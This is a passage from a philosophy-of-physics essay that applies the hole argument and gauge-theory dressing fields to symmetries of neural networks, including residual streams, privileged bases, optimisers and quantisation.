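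Descriptions can also be redundant in two ways, as one of Weatherall's examples shows. Suppose a theory of space includes a special point, the centre of the universe, that no experiment can detect. Two models that place a beach ball at different distances from the centre agree on everything observable, but they are not isomorphic, because the distances differ. To count them as the same, one has to remove the centre from the theory. The two solutions in the hole argument are already isomorphic, and on Weatherall's view there is nothing to remove. Clara Bradley and Weatherall distinguish surplus structure, which a theory could lose without losing physical content, from representational redundancy, in which a theory has several equally good copies of the same structure. A manifold substantivalist would say that the identities of the points are a further physical fact, so the hole argument involves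 more than redundant copies.

Whether a change is physical can also depend on how much of the world a model covers. Suppose we move everything in a Newtonian model three metres north. If the model represents the whole universe, the distances between bodies stay the same and no one could notice the shift. If it represents only the contents of a room, the shift changes their distances to an observer outside, who can detect it, as Pooley and Read point out about such partial models. The transformation is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell whether it makes a physical difference without knowing what the model leaves out.

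## A hole argument for a neural network

A hole diffeomorphism changes nothing that an observer outside the hole could detect. A neural network allows a similar change, which alters one hidden layer but leaves the inputs, the outputs and every other layer the same. One can therefore construct a hole argument for networks by matching parts of a network to parts of a spacetime model, though some parts match better than others.

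### One layer as the hole

Consider a linear network with one hidden layer. Its hidden representation is h = W₁x and its output is y = W₂h, so y = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix D, replace W₁ with DW₁ and W₂ with W₂D⁻¹. The hidden representation becomes Dh, but the output is still

W₂D⁻¹DW₁x = W₂W₁x = y.

In a deeper network, the change stays inside the chosen layer. An example is a network with three weights in a row and one unit per layer, given the input 1.

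| | Weights | First hidden value | Second hidden value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Network B | 2, 12, 1.25 | 2 | 24 | 30 |

Multiplying the second hidden value by 4 turns A into B. The weight before that value becomes four times as large, and the weight after it becomes a quarter as large. If the last weight stayed the same, the output would be 120, much as dragging only one of the two fields broke a law in the four-point world. Because 4 is positive, the example also works if the hidden units apply ReLU.

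In the neural network version of the argument, latent space corresponds to the manifold, and the representations and the weights next to them correspond to the fields. The hole is the second hidden layer. Berghofer and colleagues state the original argument in terms of boundary conditions, which are the values of the fields at the edge of a region. In the network, the boundary values are the first hidden value and the output.

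The closest published result concerns neural ODEs, networks whose depth is a continuous variable t instead of a number of layers. The representation x moves through latent space according to dx/dt = F(t, x), from the input at t = 0 to the output at t = T. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the very small changes to such a network that preserve its function correspond one-to-one to very small diffeomorphisms of depth and latent space together. These diffeomorphisms must leave both ends fixed and keep the depth increasing. Some of them move points only within a thin slice of the depth, so they closely resemble hole diffeomorphisms.

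### What observation can reveal

Networks A and B give the same output for every input, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing their outputs. The charge of unobservability therefore applies here too, as long as observing a network means observing its outputs.

Someone who opens the weights file can see that A has a 3 where B has a 12, just as a physicist can see that two solutions differ on paper. But the physicist can't detect the difference from within the world that the solutions describe, because, as Pooley and Read emphasise, a hole diffeomorphism moves the observer and the measuring instruments along with everything else. The network's last weight is comparable to such an instrument. When the hidden value changes from 6 to 24, the last weight changes from 5 to 1.25, so its "reading" remains 30.

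A researcher's probe, by contrast, lies outside the network and doesn't change with it. Suppose a probe trained on A estimates the input by dividing the second hidden value by 6. Applied to B, it gives 4 instead of 1. A new probe trained on B would divide by 24 and correctly give 1. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two networks by using the same probe on both, but not by training a separate probe on each. General relativity has no counterpart to this unchanged probe, at least when a model represents the whole universe. It also has no counterpart to the physical differences between two computers that store different weights, which a realist about coordinates can also appeal to.

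### What determines the hidden layer

Whether the charge of indeterminism carries over depends on what one treats as the laws.

The hole argument doesn't apply to running a finished network, because the weights on both sides of the hidden layer are already fixed. Given those weights, the input determines every value the network computes. In A, the input 1 always produces the hidden value 6, never 24.

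Now suppose we are given only the training data, the loss and the other layers. Call the weight before the hole a and the weight after it b. The data require an output of 30 for an input of 1, and the first hidden value is 2, so ab must be 15, and a can be any nonzero number. In a linear network with 256 units in the hidden layer, D has 65,536 entries, which we can choose freely as long as D is invertible. This case is the closest match to the original argument. The requirement to fit the data plays the part of the field equations, and it is covariant in the active sense, because changing the basis of a network that fits the data gives another that fits equally well.

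Many training procedures add weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the example, a² + b² is 34 for A and about 145.6 for B. The smallest value compatible with ab = 15 is 30, where a and b are both about 3.87 or both about −3.87, so the penalty leaves only the choice of sign. In a layer with many units, it leaves rotations and reflections, because these do not change the sum of the squared weights. Einstein saved determinism in 1913 by giving up general covariance. Weight decay has a similar but incomplete effect on a network.

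A training run determines both a and b, even without weight decay. Suppose the first weight stays at 2 and training continuously moves a and b in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, a process called gradient flow. Then a² and b² change at the same rate, so b² − a² keeps its initial value. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 4, the difference is 16. The only point with positive weights where ab = 15 and b² − a² = 16 is a = 3 and b = 5, so training produces network A. The table shows the results for other starting points and for a different training rule.

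| Start (a, b) | Training rule | End (a, b) | Second hidden value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | gradient flow | 3, 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 11.93, 0 | gradient flow | 12, 1.25 | 24 | 30 |
| 0, 1 | gradient flow | 3.81, 3.94 | 7.62 | 30 |
| 0, 4 | simplified Adam | 2.36, 6.36 | 4.72 | 30 |

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, describe such conserved quantities in general. For a two-layer linear network, gradient flow preserves the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ. With 256 hidden units, this matrix contains 32,896 independent numbers, too few to fix all 65,536 entries of D. The rest depends on the path that training takes, which the starting point also determines. In practice, training proceeds in steps, and they show that the quantities then drift by an amount that grows with the number of steps and the square of the step size. For a simplified version of the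 widely used optimiser Adam that moves every weight at the same speed, they found conserved quantities only when each layer has a single unit. In that case, the difference between the sizes of the two weights stays constant, which gives the last row of the table.

So the random seed, which sets the initial weights, and the optimiser together determine whether the hidden value is 6, 24 or 4.72. These factors make no difference to the function in this example. (In a large nonlinear network, the seed can also affect which function the network learns, but a hole argument compares only networks with the same function.)

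If the training process counts as the law, the charge of indeterminism fails. The hole argument, like the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test for a gauge freedom, requires two solutions that initially agree, but networks A and B have different initial weights. Gradient flow also lacks the covariance of Einstein's equations. The change that turns A into B turns the starting point (0, 4) into (0, 1), but training from (0, 1) leads to (3.81, 3.94), not to B. Gradient flow is covariant under rotations, meaning that rotating the initial weights rotates the final ones, but then the two runs differ from the start. In a true hole argument, one of two initially identical runs would later have to rotate relative to the other. Gradient flow does not allow this, because the gradient has no component along the directions that leave the function unchanged.

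Indeterminism is also less of a problem here than in physics, since nobody who trains networks expects the data to determine every weight. The useful conclusion is the more modest one that the history of a network's training, rather than what it learned to do, explains why its hidden value is 6 and not 24.

### Skip connections make the freedom global

In the three-weight network, one can change a single layer. Transformers and many other networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If f is the computation in between, the next representation is h⁺ = h + f(h). Suppose we change the basis by D at one layer and by D⁺ at the next, and adjust the weights in f so that it produces D⁺f(h). Then

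required: D⁺h⁺ = D⁺h + D⁺f(h)

computed: Dh + D⁺f(h)

because the skip connection passes Dh on unchanged. The two are equal for every h only if D⁺ = D. The same reasoning applies to the next layer and the one after it, which is why a change of basis anywhere in the residual stream requires the same change everywhere.

This considerably weakens both the analogy and the argument, because the hole can't be smaller than the entire interior of the network, from the matrix that turns words into vectors to the one that produces the output. The data and the loss still don't determine the basis that all these layers share, but the other layers now determine the basis of any single layer, which they did not do in the three-weight network. A change to the whole residual stream is therefore less like a hole diffeomorphism than like Leibniz's swap of East and West, although it is still undetectable from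 the outputs.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues encountered this restriction while compressing language models in *SliceGPT* (2024). They prove that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function after its residual stream is rotated, provided that every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream incorporates the same rotation. They wanted to align each layer with the directions in which its own representations varied most, which differed between layers. To gain the local freedom to rotate each block differently, they had to change the architecture by inserting an extra matrix into every skip connection. The existing weights could not absorb these matrices, so the compressed model has to do extra multiplications.

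Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested the requirement on an untrained transformer with about a million parameters. Applying a single rotation to all the matrices left its predictions essentially unchanged, while independent random rotations changed them significantly. They also point out that if a layer adds much more to the stream than the skip connection carries, h⁺ is approximately f(h), so neighbouring layers can have different rotations with a small error.

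The two lines of algebra assume that f can supply only D⁺f(h). If f is linear, it can also supply the missing part, (D⁺ − D)h. For example, skip connections with branch weights 1, 2 and 4 multiply their inputs by 2, 3 and 5, as network A does. Changing the branch weights to 1, 11 and 0.25 gives network B's factors of 2, 12 and 1.25, and the change is again confined to one layer. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, show that this works for linear branches of any size, and that a nonlinear branch generally can't supply the missing part. The same reasoning explains why Hashimoto and colleagues find local freedom in neural ODEs, although these are the continuous version of networks with skip connections. Hashimoto and colleagues allow F to be any smooth function that meets some mild conditions, so it can always absorb the extra term.

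Jeong and colleagues also observed the difference in training. They trained networks with 16 layers of 256 units and skip connections to recognise handwritten digits, starting from very small weights and using Adam. For each layer, they recorded the input direction that its weight matrix stretches most and compared it with the next layer's. In the linear network, these directions were almost parallel after the first pass through the data, with a cosine of 0.99. By the fifteenth pass, the cosine had fallen to about 0.19, and each layer's direction had turned by 83 to 90 degrees. Accuracy fell briefly from 0.92 to 0.61 and then recovered to 0.92, but the alignment did not return. With ReLU, the directions turned by only 15 to 31 degrees and stayed aligned, with a cosine of about 0.95.

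This turning comes from Adam's scaling of the gradient, not from the gradient itself. Adam scales the gradient separately for each weight, which gives its steps a component along the directions that leave the function unchanged. When Jeong and colleagues removed that component from every step, the linear network's directions stayed mostly aligned over the same period, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.93. They also rotated the layers of trained networks. The linear network lost its alignment but worked as well as before, while the ReLU network stopped working properly. These were single runs on a small task, but the results agree with the algebra.

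Skip connections do not restrict the freedom inside a block, for example within an attention head. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which proposes running a language model on rotated data to hide users' text, applies one rotation to the whole residual stream and a separate one within each attention block. The conserved quantities of gradient flow follow a similar pattern. Marcotte and colleagues prove that adding a skip connection to a block does not change the block's conserved quantities. But in ReLU networks with skip connections, no conserved quantity depends only on the last weight matrix of one block and the first of the next. A hole argument about queries and keys is therefore much closer to Einstein's than one about the residual stream.

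Whether a freedom is local also affects which measurements researchers can trust. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, used the Jacobian lens, which multiplies a layer's vector by a matrix J to find which words that vector is likely to lead to. J is the average rate at which the final layer's vector changes with that layer's vector. In the three-weight network, the corresponding number for the second hidden value is 5 in A and 1.25 in B. Mazaheri points out that for any language model, another model computes the same function with a differently scaled residual stream at each layer. (By the algebra above, such a model generally has to rescale its skip connections too.) Mazaheri therefore excluded every measure that depends on the overall size of J. If all the layers had to share one scale, J would stay the same, and this argument would not justify excluding any measure.

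### Two descriptions or two networks

A change of basis can be passive or active. In a passive change, a researcher describes one network in different coordinates, and the file of weights stays the same. Saying that the hidden value of A is 24 quarter-units instead of 6 units is like giving a length in centimetres instead of metres. An active change produces a second network, with different numbers in its file.

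The equations look the same in both cases, but only the active change can support a hole argument. After a passive change there is still just one network, so there aren't two possibilities to tell apart using the data. A passive change also establishes very little, because one can rewrite any description in new coordinates, even when the coordinates of the thing described matter. It does show that a researcher who reports a value of 6 should give the units.

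We can compare each coordinate in one network's file with the coordinate in the same place in the other file, or with the one that D assigns to it. A and B disagree by the first method and agree by the second. Pooley and Read's reply to Weatherall applies here too. Indeterminism needs only the place-by-place comparison, because it concerns what the value in a given place will be. The second comparison explains why the outputs can't reveal the difference.

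However, the premise that the two models represent different possibilities becomes ambiguous for networks. For spacetime, it depends on a disputed view about the identity of points. For networks, it could mean only that the files differ, which is trivially true because one contains 3 and 5 and the other contains 12 and 1.25. It could also mean that the two networks differ in what they represent, which is disputed, and the construction neither establishes nor refutes this.

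François and Ravera call a change of basis in the space of token vectors "representation covariance", and reserve "parameter redundancy" for changes inside attention heads. This distinction makes sense for a single head, because a change of basis changes the vectors that enter it. But for a whole transformer with RMSNorm, the result of Ashkboos and colleagues shows that rotating the basis can be a redundancy too. When the first and last matrices are included in the rotation, the old and new weights compute the same function from the same words.

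They write of their own method for removing the redundancy that "this is an analogy, not a literal gauge symmetry". In a gauge theory, the transformation assigns a separate group element to each point of spacetime and varies smoothly across it. The gauge potential changes by an extra term that depends on how quickly the transformation varies. A transformer has one matrix for each head and no spacetime over which that matrix could vary.

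Hashimoto and colleagues use the term "gauge symmetry", with good reason in the case of linear neural ODEs. When the change of basis varies with depth, the weights acquire the same kind of extra term that a gauge potential does. But this requires continuous depth and weights that can absorb the term, and the residual stream of a standard transformer has neither.

### Which premises transfer

| Premise of the hole argument | Does it transfer? |
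|---|---|
| Transforming one solution gives another | Yes, if a solution is any network that fits the data. No, if it must result from a given training process. With weight decay, only for rotations and reflections. |
| The change can be confined to a small region | Yes, inside attention heads and between ordinary layers. No, in the residual stream of a standard transformer. |
| No observation can reveal the difference | Yes, for outputs and for probes trained separately on each network. No, for a probe carried over unchanged or for someone reading the weights. |
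| The laws and everything outside the hole leave the inside open | Yes, given the data, the loss and the other layers, if no skip connection ties the layers together. No, given the weights, or the seed and the full training procedure. |
| Indeterminism counts against believing in the hidden difference | Hardly, since nobody expects the data to determine every weight. |
| The two models represent different possibilities | The weights certainly differ. Whether the networks differ in what they represent is still open. |

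## The case that a network's coordinates are real

On the most literal view, "the second hidden value of network A is 6" states a fact about A. Network B has 24 in the same place, so the two networks differ in that respect, even though they always give the same output. There is more reason to hold this view about networks than to hold the corresponding view about spacetime points.

According to Leibniz equivalence, the two solutions in the hole argument describe one physical situation, but networks A and B are two things. Both files can be stored on the same disk, where A's 3 and 5 and B's 12 and 1.25 correspond to different physical states, and both networks can run at the same time. The hidden values also affect the output. If an engineer overwrites the second hidden value with 12 during a run, A's output rises from 30 to 60, while B's falls from 30 to 15. We can therefore say that A and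 B differ without believing in unobservable facts about identity.

A realist about coordinates can add that the symmetries are exact only in an idealised picture that leaves out how engineers train and compress networks. Many training and compression methods treat some coordinate systems differently from others.

### Why trained transformers have special axes

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged if the network's design encourages features to align with its axes. A layer of ReLU units has such a basis. The residual stream of a transformer should not have one, apart from small effects of normalisation, because the layers read from it and write to it through matrices that could use any directions equally well. If a feature points in a random direction in d dimensions, its component along each axis is about 1/√d of its length, so no coordinate should stand out.

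Some coordinates stand out. *BERT Busters* (2021) describes a few in BERT, an early transformer language model, and its relatives. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters but badly damaged performance. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had extreme values in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters.

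They measured the effect by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates after rescaling to mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve, the distribution that random feature directions would produce, and nearly 1,280 for a vector with one nonzero coordinate out of 1,280. The model's kurtosis was far above 3. Randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3.

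Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. The outliers remained when they replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike. Rotating the whole trained model changed its loss much less than using a different random seed would have, so the finished model did not need its original axes, even with the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the first, all layers shared one rotation, and outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. In the second, each layer had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models trained as well as the original. The special axes therefore seemed to be a side effect of training, and Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was Adam, which scales each weight's step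 separately.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model twice on children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent, which steps along the gradient whatever the axes, it stayed at about 0, though training needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the outliers also vanish if Adam computes its running averages in a rotated basis.

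In larger models, Adam does not seem to be the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. With Adam, the excess kurtosis was 1,818.56. Muon, an optimiser that transforms the update to each weight matrix as a whole, reduced it to 1,575.12 when Adam still trained the word embeddings, and to 361.35 when Muon trained those too. It fell to 0.04 when they combined Muon with a normalisation that has one gain for all coordinates and with extra matrices that spread out any outliers from the embeddings. So separate gains for each coordinate probably contribute too. Elhage and colleagues could not have found this by changing only the normalisation, because they were still using Adam.

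A coordinate can take extreme values without standing for anything in particular. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) looked for content in the axes of 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for the matching. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one of the models before matching would not change the correlation. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with randomly rotated ones, and it was higher with the original axes in every pair of models.

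The original axes also matched brain scans of people reading the same sentences slightly better, with a correlation of 0.071 versus 0.052 in one of two experiments. The same was true of linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. But in each comparison, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes only "partially canonical".

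This is better evidence for the realist than the outliers are, because a pattern that recurs in models with different starting weights, and even different architectures, can't be an accident of one training run. But the pattern is largely a product of training. Between models of the same size trained from different seeds, the gap between original and rotated axes was about 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 afterwards. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may lead some residual coordinates to take most of their input from a few units in the layers with nonlinearities, whose axes are privileged anyway.

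### An axis added on purpose

In *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) removed the rotational freedom of attention heads by adding a bias vector to every query and another to every value. They drew the biases at random for each batch and did not train them. The 64 coordinates of the query bias had a mean of 0.5, which gave the head a preferred direction. The attention a token receives therefore includes a factor that grows exponentially with the dot product of its key and the query bias.

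They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens. The table gives the best validation loss from two seeds.

| Optimiser | Ordinary attention | With both biases |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimisers that improved respect the rotational symmetry at least approximately, while AdamW, a common variant of Adam, already breaks it. Energy Conserving Descent treats training as motion without friction. Its improvement shrank to about 0.03 with a more standard activation function, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the rest of the architecture.

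The trained models used the new direction. For each head, Silverstein and colleagues found the 15 tokens whose keys aligned most closely with the bias. In models trained with Energy Conserving Descent, their mean cosine with the bias was 0.73, compared with 0.49 for the same direction in models without the biases. In one first-layer head, the keys of "Given" and "Considering" had a cosine of 0.936 with the bias, while those of word fragments such as "oll" pointed the opposite way. The added direction made part of the model's relational structure easier to read here, although François and Ravera object that adding preferred directions may obscure such structure.

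### Copies that come apart

Compression gives different results for copies that compute the same function. Quantisation rounds numbers to a coarse grid to save memory. With four bits, a common method divides the largest absolute value by seven and rounds everything to a multiple of the result. The vector (7, 0.4) becomes (7, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees before rounding, then rotating it back, gives about (6.87, 0.53), which is closer to the original. Pruning, which deletes the weights nearest to zero, also depends on the axes, since a rotation can turn the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), neither of which is near zero.

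In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied 100 random rotations to the language model LLaMA-2 7B. All the rotated copies compute the same function at full precision. With weights and activations rounded to four bits, the best copy scored 13 percentage points higher than the worst on average across a set of reasoning tasks. Rotation matrices whose entries all have the same magnitude did better overall, but their scores still varied by 6 points.

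Copies can also diverge if training continues. Suppose networks A and B must output a lower value to fit new data, and the optimiser lowers each of their last two weights by 0.1, as a simplified version of Adam would.

| | Last two weights before | Last two weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3, 5 | 2.9, 4.9 | 28.42 |
| Network B | 12, 1.25 | 11.9, 1.15 | 27.37 |

For B to match A, its larger weight would have to fall by 0.4 and its smaller one by 0.025. The gradient for the larger weight is a quarter of the corresponding gradient in A, but the optimiser would have to take a step four times as large. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that no standard optimiser does this when both copies use the same learning rate. Gradient descent takes a smaller step than it does in A, and Adam takes a step of the same size.

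Kim tested the consequences on a transformer with 123.8 million parameters. Partway through training, Kim multiplied some weight matrices by a constant and divided the matrices paired with them by the same constant, which hardly changed the validation loss, then resumed training. The final perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling. *Position* (2024) cites two transformers that had equal pre-training loss but differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. This case is less direct because equal loss doesn't guarantee that two models compute the same function.

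*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent keeps copies of a network equivalent if they differ only by a rotation, but Adam does not. When Adam computed its steps in a randomly rotated version of the space of all weights, training was 16% slower for GPT-2 and 96% slower for a small vision transformer. These rotations mixed weights from different layers, however, so the result is only weak evidence about the axes of any one latent space. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same unit did no harm, and some rotations calculated from the gradients made training faster than the ordinary axes did.

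### Differences that need not be differences in content

This shows that copies with the same function can differ in ways that matter to engineers, but not that they represent different things. A Celsius thermometer that reads 20 and a Fahrenheit thermometer that reads 68 are physically different, but they represent the same temperature.

The engineer set the second hidden value to 12, which doubles it in A and halves it in B. Doubling the value in both makes both output 60. The engineer assumed that setting the same number makes the same change in both, which is the point in dispute.

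A similar answer applies to further training. The different outcomes depend on the optimiser as well as on the weights. Kim shows that the two copies train identically if one first rescales the matrices in each pair to the same overall size as each other, adjusts Adam's running averages to match, and then uses the same data and settings. For A and B, this would make both of the last two weights about 3.87. A realist may rightly answer that how a network learns is a real property of it, but if the two copies stored different information about the world, it would be strange for a change of units to remove the difference.

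Suppose that coordinate 17, one of the special axes of the residual stream, tracks the pleasantness of words, and that we rotate the whole model. Coordinate 17 will no longer track pleasantness, but some direction in the rotated model will have exactly the same value as the old coordinate for every word. The correlations that de Varda and colleagues found with other models and with brain scans therefore still exist in the rotated copy, along directions that are not axes. Both copies respond to pleasantness, but only the original does so along an axis, which is a result of its training. Similarly, the dot product of Silverstein and colleagues' query bias with a key stays the same if we rotate the bias, queries and keys together.

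The online notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this reasoning to single units. Unit 37 of a network may represent someone's face, but if the network has a symmetry such as rotation, there are equivalent networks in which no single unit does. In that case, such a simple code arose by luck, from the optimiser and the starting weights. Whether this argument holds depends on the layer.

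### A ReLU layer and a value space

A network can compute the absolute value of x with two ReLU units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first unit responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones. Before the nonlinearity, the hidden vector is (x, −x). Rotating it clockwise by 45 degrees gives (0, −√2·x), and ReLU then turns this into (0, 0) for every positive x. The inputs 1 and 5 now produce the same hidden vector, so no readout can recover their absolute values.

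The axes affect what the network computes here, because ReLU sets negative values to zero in each coordinate separately. One can still reorder the units or rescale them by positive factors, but one unit will always respond only to positive inputs and the other only to negative ones. The notebook's argument does not apply to copies that differ only in these ways. If unit 37 responds to a face, one unit in every such copy does too, though its number may differ and its values may be larger or smaller.

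That makes the axis real, but it doesn't settle what the unit represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that features often don't align with the axes even in a privileged basis. A unit may respond to faces, car doors and the colour green, and a researcher who names it after the faces describes only part of what it responds to.

Unlike some other coordinates in a network, an attention head's value coordinates can be replaced with mixtures of them without changing the head's output. Suppose that a head has two value coordinates, p for whether a word is plural and q for whether it is in the past tense. A copy of the head can store (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2 instead, with an output matrix that undoes the mixing. Both heads pass the same vectors to the rest of the model. "The first value coordinate encodes plurals" is true only of the original head, but nothing outside the head depends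 on this difference. If training with Adam happened to produce the original, that would explain why a researcher finds it easy to read, but the copy carries the same information about plurals to the same places.

This holds only while the head computes precisely enough. Liu and colleagues also rotate each head's value space, because engineers often store the values in four bits. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as ReLU does, so two rotated copies give slightly different outputs after rounding. The axes of the value space then affect what the network computes, and a claim about them can be true or false of the compressed model even if it was only a matter of description in the original.

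## The case that only invariant relations are content

A claim about one coordinate can be true of a network and false of a copy that computes the same function. Researchers can avoid such claims by describing the network's vectors relative to one another. Suppose the network represents a third input as h₃ = (1, 1), in addition to the earlier vectors h₁ = (1, 0) and h₂ = (0, 1). The shear D sends h₁, h₂ and h₃ to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The third vector's coordinates have changed, but it is still the sum of the other two.

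To write this relation as a formula, let u be the matrix whose columns are h₁ and h₂. The shear turns u into Du and h₃ into Dh₃, so

(Du)⁻¹(Dh₃) = u⁻¹D⁻¹Dh₃ = u⁻¹h₃.

The result is (1, 1) in both versions, meaning one part h₁ and one part h₂. The readout becomes invariant in the same way. Wu is (2, 3) before and after the shear, where 2 and 3 are the outputs for h₁ and h₂.

On the relational view, a network's internal content consists only of invariant relations, and coordinates are just a way to write them down. François and Ravera come closest to this view. Inspired by the dressing field method from physics, they propose to reformulate a transformer's states, attention and training in terms of such relations.

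### Dressing fields in physics

In a gauge theory, fields have internal values, such as a phase angle, and one can change these values by a different amount at each point without changing anything observable. A gauge transformation γ turns the matter field φ into γ⁻¹φ and the gauge potential A, which relates internal values at neighbouring points, into γ⁻¹Aγ + γ⁻¹dγ. The last term depends on how quickly γ varies from point to point.

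A dressing field u is a quantity that turns into γ⁻¹u under the same transformation. The dressed matter field is u⁻¹φ, and it is invariant because

(γ⁻¹u)⁻¹(γ⁻¹φ) = u⁻¹γγ⁻¹φ = u⁻¹φ.

In the network example, D corresponds to γ⁻¹. The dressed potential is u⁻¹Au + u⁻¹du, which is the formula for a gauge transformation with u in place of γ. Berghofer and François (2024) stress in *Dressing vs. Fixing* that physicists should build u from the fields the theory already contains, not add it by hand. The dressed fields then describe some of the theory's variables relative to others.

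The simplest case is electromagnetism with a charged field whose values are complex numbers, each with a size ρ and a phase θ. The phase supplies the dressing field, u = e^{iθ}. The dressed matter field is then ρ, and the dressed potential is A + dθ. Suppose the phase is 30° at one place and 50° at a nearby one, and the potential contributes 10° along the line between them. The invariant total is 10 + (50 − 30) = 30 degrees. A gauge transformation might lower the two phases by 5° and 25°, so that both are 25°. It then raises the potential's contribution from 10° to 30°, and the total is still 30 + 0 = 30 degrees. The phases and the potential are physical only in this combination.

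The method fails where the charged field is zero, because zero has no phase. Similarly, h₁ and h₂ can't serve as reference vectors if they point the same way, because u then has no inverse.

### Dressing and gauge fixing

Gauge fixing uses a convention to select one description from each orbit. For example, the convention could be to always use the version of the network in which h₁ is (1, 0) and h₂ is (0, 1). In that version h₃ is (1, 1), the same pair of numbers that dressing produced, which raises the question of whether the two methods differ.

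Berghofer and François argue that dressing differs from gauge fixing because a dressing field is not a gauge transformation. Under a gauge transformation γ, another gauge transformation η becomes γ⁻¹ηγ, whereas a dressing field u becomes γ⁻¹u. A gauge-fixed field is still a field of the original kind, so it can be transformed again. Dressed fields belong to a different mathematical space, on which the gauge group no longer acts. The *Lecture Notes on Symmetry Reduction via the Dressing Field Method* (2026) add that experiments always test the dressed theory, never a gauge-fixed version.

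Gauge fixing is sometimes a form of dressing. The Lorenz condition in electromagnetism requires the divergence of the potential, a particular sum of its rates of change, to be zero. A physicist can assume a potential that meets this condition, or start from any potential A and calculate the shift λ that makes A meet it. If someone has already shifted A by α, the calculation gives λ − α, so the final potential is the same either way. The calculated shift therefore behaves as a dressing field. *Gauge Fixing in QFT and the Dressing Field Method* (2024) uses gauge-fixing conditions in this way to construct dressing fields for quantum theories.

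Berghofer and François report that the philosopher David Wallace sees no real distinction between dressing and gauge fixing, and that Wallace, Ward Struyve and Henrique Gomes consider gauge fixing sufficient for extracting a theory's physical content. Berghofer and François concede that the dressed fields correspond one-to-one to the gauge-fixed ones. For networks, this means that the two methods give the same information, provided that the convention is stated with the numbers. The claim "h₃ is (1, 1)" is false of the sheared copy, but adding "when h₁ and h₂ are the axes" makes it true of both copies, and it then expresses the same fact as h₃ = h₁ + h₂.

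### Holes in fibre bundles

Physicists describe internal values with a fibre bundle, which attaches a copy of an internal space, called a fibre, to every point of spacetime. In electromagnetism, each fibre is a circle of possible phases. Berghofer and colleagues ask whether such a bundle exists in its own right, as substantivalists believe spacetime does.

A gauge transformation slides points along their fibres without changing their positions in spacetime. Suppose it does this only above a small region. The hole is then the set of fibres above that region, and the rest follows the original argument. The old and new solutions differ only in the values at fibre points inside the hole. If these points have an identity of their own, the field equations don't determine which solution occurs. Holger Lyre and Richard Healey had already raised this internal version of the hole argument, and Berghofer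 and colleagues combine it with the original argument about spacetime.

They also extend Einstein's reply by taking the physical content at a fibre point to be the pairing of the gauge field's value there with the matter field's value there. A transformation that moves both values leaves them paired. Dressed fields express such pairings directly. Inside the hole, the transformation multiplies φ and u by the same factor, which cancels in u⁻¹φ, so both solutions have the same dressed fields. The dressed fields obey equations of the same form as the original fields do, but their equations have a unique solution for given initial data.

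For spacetime, the dressing field uses some fields as coordinates for the others. For example, the values of four matter fields can label events, and the dressed metric is the metric at the event with a given set of labels. The earlier statement that φ is 10 where g is 5 is a dressed description of this kind.

Berghofer and colleagues conclude that the bundle is real, but only as a structural quality of the fields, a view they regard as a form of sophisticated substantivalism. As with Einstein's original reply, someone who believes in fibre points can accept every dressed equation and still hold that the description is incomplete.

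A theory can also have more than one dressing. If it has two charged fields, the phase of either can serve as u, and Berghofer and colleagues interpret the switch as a change of physical reference frame. In the network, one could use h₁ and h₃ as reference vectors instead. Then h₂ = h₃ − h₁ has the coordinates (−1, 1), which express the same relation in another frame. One can often also multiply u by a factor that depends on none of the fields, which gives a continuous family of dressed descriptions. This freedom is harder to interpret. Berghofer and colleagues admit that someone could construct a new hole argument from this family, but they answer that the freedom is purely formal and encodes nothing physical. Their answer is plausible, but it is a judgement about what is physical, and such judgements were already in dispute.

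### A transformer in invariant terms

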